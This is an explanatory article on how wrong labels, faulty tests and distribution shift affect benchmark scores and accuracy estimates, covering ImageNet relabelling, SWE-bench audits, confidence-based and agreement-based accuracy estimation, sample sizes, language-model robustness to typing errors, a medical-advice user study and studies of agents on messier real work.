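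The published ImageNet-A appears even cleaner, perhaps because its builders later had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator checked 200 of its images, could not decide on 60, and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. Depending on how many of the 60 are mislabeled, the share of wrong labels among the 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

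### Rankings after correction

Guo also corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 crops it was tested on. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, every label that the benchmark accepts is wrong. Yet the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when Guo accepted only the classes that are actually in the picture. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became right, while 13% of those previously marked right became wrong because they had matched wrong labels. The two changes almost cancelled out because the model originally had more right answers than wrong ones.

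When Guo added the correct classes but still accepted the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This version uses slightly more images, but most of the increase arises because the added labels can make a wrong answer count as correct but can't make a correct answer count as wrong.

The rankings changed little. Under the stricter scoring, the rank correlation between the original and corrected orders of all 103 models (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical) was 0.93. This means about 3 or 4 of every 100 pairs of models switched order. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

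Comparisons between types of model were less stable. Before the labels were corrected, models that connect images with text scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Afterwards, they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted. But AI models supplied many of those corrections. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the shortfall only shrank, from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

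### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

In a coding benchmark, automated tests do the job of labels. A model receives a description of a problem in some software and writes a change to the code. It gets credit if the changed program passes tests that the model has not seen. If the tests reject a share s of correct solutions and accept a share w of wrong ones,

measured pass rate = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)w

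where a is the share of tasks that the model really solves. The earlier formula is the special case in which s and w are equal. With error rates of 20%, the results would be:

| Tasks really solved | Overly strict tests (s = 20%) | Weak tests (w = 20%) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 36% | 32% |
| 70% | 56% | 76% | 62% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% | 74% |

Strict tests lower the scores of good models the most, because good models have more correct solutions that can be wrongly rejected, while weak tests raise the scores of poor models the most. When the tests have both faults, the gap between the best and worst models in the table shrinks from 70 points to 42.

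SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public Python projects. Experts had already screened them for faults before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

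- 35.5% had tests that required details the description did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.
- 5.1% had other problems.

These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a model often failed, and as with the ImageNet pictures, tasks selected this way are more likely to have scoring errors. Selecting failed tasks is also a poor way to find weak tests, since models tend to pass those.

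OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. Unfair tests like this can favor models that already know the missing details from training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

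Later in 2026, the company withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the audit could have missed some broken tasks.

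The faults included overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10 points of its score came from broken tasks. OpenAI's figures do not separate the correct solutions among those passes from incomplete ones that weak tests let through. A later section covers software maintainers' reviews of code that has passed its tests, which provide more direct evidence of how often tests accept incomplete solutions.

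## Predicting noisy accuracy from clean accuracy

Developers often must choose a model before they have any labelled deployment data. Clean accuracy can help them choose if models that do better on clean data also do better in deployment, but even a correct ranking does not show how much accuracy the chosen model will lose. Research on this question covers many domain shifts besides noise, so it usually compares in-distribution accuracy (on data from the same distribution as the training data) with out-of-distribution accuracy (on data from a different distribution).

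### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues compared the two in more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They trained many models on the same dataset, tested each one on held-out data of the same kind and on data of another kind, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The points usually fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. This function converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted line is

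Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Some of the fits were much better than others:

| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs in the same classes (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs in the same classes (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 0.98 |
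| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other sites | 0.88 with pretraining, 0.54 without |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | Samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

The wildlife figures use the F1 score, which combines missed animals and false alarms, instead of accuracy. Where the fit was good, training longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the settings mostly moved a model along the line. Few of these changes made a model more accurate on the new data than its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

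A good fit can go with a large drop. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line for CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial snow and got a = 0.762 and b = −0.289, with an R² of 0.97. That line gives:

| In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy in snow | Drop | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| 95% | 83% | 12 points | 3.3 |
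| 99% | 93% | 6 points | 6.9 |

The models keep the same ranking, but one that is wrong on one in ten clean photographs is wrong on one in four snowy ones. Developers also can't find the line's coefficients, a and b, from clean accuracy alone. They need labelled examples of the new data to fit the line directly.

### When a line should appear

Miller and colleagues describe a simple case that produces such a line. Two classes have normally distributed features with the same spread in every direction, and the classifier is linear. If the shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread by γ, the line has a slope of α/γ. For example, doubling the spread halves every probit value, so a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%. The class means can also move in a random direction, which makes little difference when there are many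 features, as long as the direction is unrelated to the classifier.

The linear relationship can fail when noise affects some features much more than others, as in the earlier two-feature example. This may explain the poor fit for Gaussian noise in the table.

Miller and colleagues had ImageNet models classify CIFAR-10 photographs without training on CIFAR-10. These models also deviated from the line, losing less accuracy on the new photographs than it predicted. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10 too closely. The ImageNet models still lost some accuracy, but people do about equally well on both sets, so the rest of the drop probably doesn't come from lost information either.

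### Clean scores that fail to rank models

In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The new test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data and stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model barely changed the R² between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate different stains raised R² to 0.77.

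The test set may be part of the problem, since all the patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides. Miller and colleagues simulated this by building test sets of 10,000 pictures from altered copies of a smaller number of CIFAR photographs. R² was 0.66 with few originals and 0.94 with many.

A flawed in-distribution test can also hide differences between models. In an early version of the wildlife data, photos from the same burst could appear in both the training set and the in-distribution test set. Models pretrained on ImageNet all scored well on that test but differed widely at new sites. Similarly, the speech recognisers described earlier differed little on clean speech but greatly in heavy noise.

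### Wrong labels that reverse the ranking

A model that has memorised wrong training labels can do better on clean data and worse after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two classes, below 5 and 5 or above, and flipped some of the labels at random. They then gave each digit a colour partly linked to its recorded label. The out-of-distribution test set had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and label.

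They trained networks of different widths until each one fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With few wrong labels, the networks that did better in distribution also did better out of distribution. With more wrong labels, the correlation became negative. The colours followed the recorded labels, so they probably helped the networks fit wrong labels that didn't match the shapes of the digits.

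The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matched a fixed pairing with the region of the world, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 0.5, trained nearly 400 networks and tested them on images from a later period:

- With the shortcut but no added label noise, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive.
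- With the shortcut and label noise, it was negative for networks that fitted every training label.
- With the same data, it was positive but weaker for networks that did not fit every label.
- With label noise but no shortcut, it was almost zero.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, because only some of the networks that did not fit every label had stopped training early. Others were narrower or had stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complex solutions).

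Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear classifiers. It assumes that a few signal features determine the class and that the shift changes only the other features, which they call nuisance features. A shift is then likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one under three conditions:

1. The classifier gives noticeable weight to many nuisance features.
2. On average, the shift moves those features in the direction that lowers the score for the correct class.
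3. The original score was not far above the decision threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features, and the shift moves each one by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, so an example that scored 2 now scores −3 and gets the wrong label. With ten such features, the score would fall only to 1.5 and the label would stay correct.

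Memorising wrong labels helps create the first condition. The signal features point to the true class, so the classifier has to use nuisance features to fit the wrong labels. In simulations with 20% wrong labels, a larger training set made the classifier use more nuisance features, improved in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

The second condition is strong because, in these simulations, Sanyal and colleagues chose each shift after training to oppose the classifier's weights. Ordinary noise that pushes features in random directions would do less damage. As they turned the shift away from the most harmful direction, the correlation gradually became positive again. The digit and satellite experiments are better evidence that the reversal can happen without a shift aimed at one model, but both relied on shortcuts that the researchers added.

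### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled deployment data, which is usually plentiful. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work for every distribution shift.

An invented example shows why. Two bird species, A and B, are equally common in the reference data. A trill is audible in 90% of A's clips and 30% of B's, and the classifier answers A whenever there is a trill, which makes it 80% accurate. In deployment, 42% of the clips contain a trill. At least three explanations fit:

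- A now makes up only 20% of the clips, but each species sounds the same as before. Accuracy is 74%.
- The mix of clips has changed, but a clip with or without a trill is as likely to be A as before. Accuracy is 82%.
- The species are still equally common, but distance has reduced the share of A's clips with an audible trill to 54%. Accuracy is 62%.

The unlabelled clips look the same in all three cases, so an estimate has to assume one of them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed, as in the second case. Input noise usually changes P(Y | X), as explained earlier.

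### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the classifier's confidence in its answers. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten clean validation examples right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55

ATC sets a threshold that 80% of these values exceed, to match the accuracy. Here 0.70 would do. The eight examples above the threshold need not be the eight correct ones. On ten unlabelled deployment examples, the confidences are:

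0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52, 0.51

Five of them exceed 0.70, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy. The simpler method of averaging the confidences would give 73%.

ATC assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold still matches the share of wrong answers after the shift. Garg and colleagues tested this on image datasets and found the following average errors, in percentage points. "New kinds" means the test set contains types of animal or object that were missing from the training data but belong to one of its broad classes.

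| Test | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better throughout, but its estimates were still off by 11 to 18 points on these two sets of new kinds, where a classifier can be confident but wrong about things it has never seen.

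Noise can have the same effect. In the earlier one-feature example, the classifier was 97.7% accurate on clean data and least confident about readings near 0, so ATC would set its threshold so that the 2.3% of clean readings closest to 0 fall below it. After the noise, only about 5% of readings are that close to 0, so ATC would estimate 95% accuracy. The true accuracy is 81.4%, because the noise has pushed many readings well past 0 to the wrong side, where the classifier is confident. The corruption results in the table are much better than this, presumably because image networks often become less confident when a picture is damaged.

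ATC's error also depends on which confidence measure it uses. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a test on artificially shifted heart images from only the two rarest classes. Average confidence was off by 15.1 points and ATC by 3.2. Using energy as the confidence measure raised ATC's error to 18.8 points, and adding class-specific thresholds reduced it to 4.5.

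*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the class mix in the training data. An alternative called POT, which uses the training mix as its reference, was less sensitive to this shift, and most of its estimates were within 10 points. POT could still go wrong if the true class mix changes in use.

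### Agreement between networks

Baek and colleagues' method needs several networks instead of one. The agreement between two networks is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to lie on almost the same line. The basic method has four steps:

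1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on clean data and on unlabelled deployment data.
2. Apply the probit function and fit a line to the pairs.
3. Check how closely the pairs follow the line.
4. Use the line to convert each network's clean accuracy into an estimate for deployment.

In the snow example, the agreement line has a = 0.766 and b = −0.266. For a network with 95% clean accuracy, it predicts a noisy accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 83.3% from the line fitted to labelled data.

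A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its average errors, in percentage points, were:

| New data | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.97 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
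| Camelyon17 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

The third step is the main advantage over ATC, because developers who see a poor fit know not to trust the estimate. A good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though. The fit for CIFAR-10.2 was excellent, but the estimates were still off by almost 4 points. Developers with only one network can use versions saved at different points in its training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on one set of new CIFAR photographs and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

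Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier. The one-feature example shows how the match can fail. Two rules with thresholds of 0 and 0.1 both drop from about 98% accuracy on clean readings to 81% on noisy ones, but their agreement drops only from 98.9% to 97.6%. They still agree because the noise causes them to make the same mistakes.

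A large general-purpose model may make different mistakes from the classifier being evaluated. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the two models' predictions and estimate the classifier's accuracy from how well it agrees with the result. They report substantial improvements over earlier methods, but the estimate would still be too high when both models make the same mistakes.

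### The case for testing in actual use

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that the only true way to evaluate a model for a particular use is to test it on data from that use. They reason that a benchmark score predicts deployment errors only if the test images vary in the same ways as the deployment images. Wildlife camera pictures vary in distance, angle, background and the other species present, and no finite test set covers all the combinations.

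In their most striking example, a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife pictures from 18 studies in the United States was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray adds that a failing model may still seem very confident. ATC overestimates accuracy when this happens.

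The article, an opinion piece built on earlier studies, claims that most measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow settings. Miller and colleagues' results don't support so strong a claim. Clean scores ranked models well on many of the shifts they tested, and fairly well even on images from new wildlife cameras when the models were pretrained. But models can keep their ranking even if accuracy falls from 97% to 36%, so the article's argument is much stronger against using clean scores to estimate accuracy after a shift than against using them to choose between models.

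O’Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want papers to link to online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled pictures.

### How many labelled examples a test needs

A local test can be quite small. If a classifier gets a share p of n randomly chosen deployment examples right, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

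p ± 1.96 √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

Solving for n gives the number of labels needed:

| Margin of error | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 80% | Accuracy near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | – |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 73 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 203 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 457 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 1,825 |

For most accuracies, about 250 to 400 labels are therefore enough for a margin of 5 points, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Even 100 labels would reveal a drop as large as the one in the wildlife example, because at 36% accuracy the interval would run from about 27% to 45%.

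The formula fails for very small samples or accuracies near 100%. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 examples right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 83% to 100%.

Comparing two models takes fewer labels if both classify the same examples. Suppose only the first model is right on 10% of examples and only the second is right on 5%, so their accuracies differ by 5 points. Estimating that difference to within 5 points takes about 227 shared examples. If the models had accuracies of 80% and 75% and were tested on separate samples, it would take about 534 examples per model.

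Detectors of rare events need far larger samples. If 1% of conversations are positive, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 positives, and a detection rate of 80% measured on them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

Unlabelled data can help decide when to collect new labels. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses confidence signals to detect a likely fall in accuracy without labels from deployment. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled data, which could reduce the number of labels needed but depends on assumptions about the data.

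All these sample sizes assume independent examples with correct labels. Clips from the same recorder on the same day tend to be easy or hard together. If a sample has 20 clips from each of 50 days, and the correlation between results from the same day is 0.1, its 1,000 clips are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 345

independent ones. Labelling fewer clips per day on more days would give a narrower interval for the same work. The interval also applies only to the places and conditions in the sample, so thousands of tissue patches from one hospital cannot show how accurate a model will be at the next.

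## Benchmark scores and results in messier work

People also rely on scores from clean data when they choose a language model or an agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Most benchmarks give these systems well-written questions or clearly described tasks, with answers that a program can check. Such benchmarks are called proxy benchmarks because they only partly resemble the work people want the system to do.

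Real work can differ from a benchmark in its inputs, its task and its standard of success. Users make typing errors, which add noise to the input but rarely change the right answer. A model that does well on medical exam questions may be used for a different task, such as helping a worried person decide whether to see a doctor. Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough for the people who maintain the program.

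### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates typing mistakes. It works in three steps:

1. It picks words at random, favouring long ones.
2. It picks a position in each word, usually towards the middle or end.
3. It replaces the letter there with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, deletes one, or swaps two letters that different hands would type.

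The program bases its typing errors on each language's keyboard layout and leaves numbers alone, so the errors can't change the figures in a maths problem. In English, people judged an average of 10 out of 15 altered sentences to look natural, compared with 4.8 when the errors ignored the keyboard.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families on reading, reasoning, maths and translation. With one typing error for every ten words, the average results of the instruction-tuned models (those with further training in following requests) were:

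| Model | Score with errors | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Gemma's relative drops fit this conclusion, but its smallest and largest models lost about the same number of points. Qwen's largest model was no more robust than its smallest by either measure.

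The size of the loss depended on the task. Qwen's scores hardly changed at this error rate when it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Maths scores fell more, probably because one misread word can make every later step wrong. With seven errors for every ten words, Qwen's maths score fell from about 40 to about 27. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost as many points as the untuned ones, or more. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss either.

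Clean scores could also give the wrong impression of which languages a model handles best. On clean text, Gemma averaged 57.3 in Russian and 56.4 in English. With one error for every ten words, it averaged 50.5 in Russian and 57.5 in English. Each language's average covers a different set of tasks, so this comparison is rough.

The kind of simulated error also affected scores. At four errors for every ten words, one Gemma model scored 42.7 on maths with the realistic errors and 26.0 with errors that weren't based on the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic errors better because their training data contains similar ones. If so, a test that inserts random letters would overstate how much accuracy models lose in actual use.

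### Clean accuracy and robustness in 41 models

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. In intent classification, a model picks the purpose of a request from a fixed list. For example, "wake me at seven" is a request to set an alarm.

They altered 500 requests to voice assistants, which had 60 possible intents, and looked mainly at the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30%. Putting everything in lower case changed nothing, and removing punctuation changed very little. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. Typing errors lowered it by anywhere from 1.3 to 25.9 points:

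| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with typing errors | Accuracy with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all the models, 9.4 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it was a point behind that model on requests with typing errors. With only 500 requests, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two models were practically equal there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's result also shows that at least 35 points of the DeepSeek model's error were avoidable.

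Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typing errors. They base this on individual models such as these and do not report a correlation across all 28 models. They also generated the errors only once, so another random set could change the figures. Even so, the result suggests that clean scores may not rank language models as well as they ranked image classifiers on many of the shifts in the previous section.

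Some clean tests hardly distinguish between models. On SNIPS, a set of requests with only seven intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged about 20% across all the datasets. On real requests to a fantasy cricket service, with 53 intents, the best model scored 53.7%.

### People asking models for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) compared what language models can do alone with what people achieve when they use them. The study had 1,298 participants in the UK.

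Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five actions, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly used web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

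The models did well when they received the full scenario directly:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

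Much of the failure occurred in the interaction between the models and their users. On average across the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of cases when the models were tested alone and in 68.6% of the conversations, a drop of about 26 points. The share fell by at least another 34 points in people's final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

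Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant, so their selection was only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

When a user leaves out a symptom, that information is lost if the model has to answer immediately. But a model can ask about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, so some of this loss was probably avoidable.

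Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. In the first, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. A model's scores were largely unrelated to how well people using it did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

The other test replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both higher rates than real participants achieved. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was not clearly related to that of real participants.

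The participants worked from written scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it differently. The study ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using those models would do better too.

### Messier tasks for agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, looked at what makes tasks hard for agents working alone. They work at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. For software and research tasks that took people from a minute to many hours, they noted which of 16 "messiness" factors were present. For example:

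- The agent has no easy way to check its answer.
- A mistake can be impossible to undo.
- The surroundings change while the agent works.
- The agent has to find information that it could not know in advance.
- The instructions don't fully explain how people will judge the result.

A task's messiness score is the number of messiness factors it has. Longer tasks tended to be messier, so Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length.

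The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each factor lowers the success rate by about 8 percentage points, even a score of 9 would mean a success rate about 47 points lower than on an average task of the same length. That calculation extrapolates beyond the data, though, and a straight line would eventually predict success rates below zero.

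Models improved about as much on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the less messy and the more messy half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had levelled off.

Kwa and colleagues chose the factors they expected to matter for agents rather than a neutral sample of everything that makes work messy. The ratings may therefore exaggerate the effect of messiness in general, and they may fit later models less well.

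One small experiment shows that a task can become messier for people without becoming harder for a model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the name of the report, and guessed when it found nothing. Without that name, it searched more widely. The experiment had only about a hundred runs in total, so the increase could be due to chance, but the transcripts make this explanation plausible.

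### Maintainers' reviews of AI-written code

Maintainers of a real project may reject a code change that passes a benchmark's automated tests, because they also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much this stricter standard matters.

Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the faulty tests described earlier. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

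Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

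- automated score: about 58%
- raw acceptance rate: about 23%
- adjusted acceptance rate: about 33%

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes had broken other code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainers thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models' raw success rate was still 23.8 points below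 their automated score.

The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid solution for only one task.

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks during their review, and they might have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The study covers only three projects and one way of running the models as agents.

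It is less clear whether the gap was growing, and METR calls the evidence weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### The Remote Labor Index

Research benchmarks often test isolated skills, so they give limited insight into how much work AI can automate, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The index instead gives agents complete freelance projects and uses a standard closer to a paying customer's. The projects cover fields including architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*).

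According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000, or an average of $600 per project. People compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The highest rate rose quickly:

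| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before the July 2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

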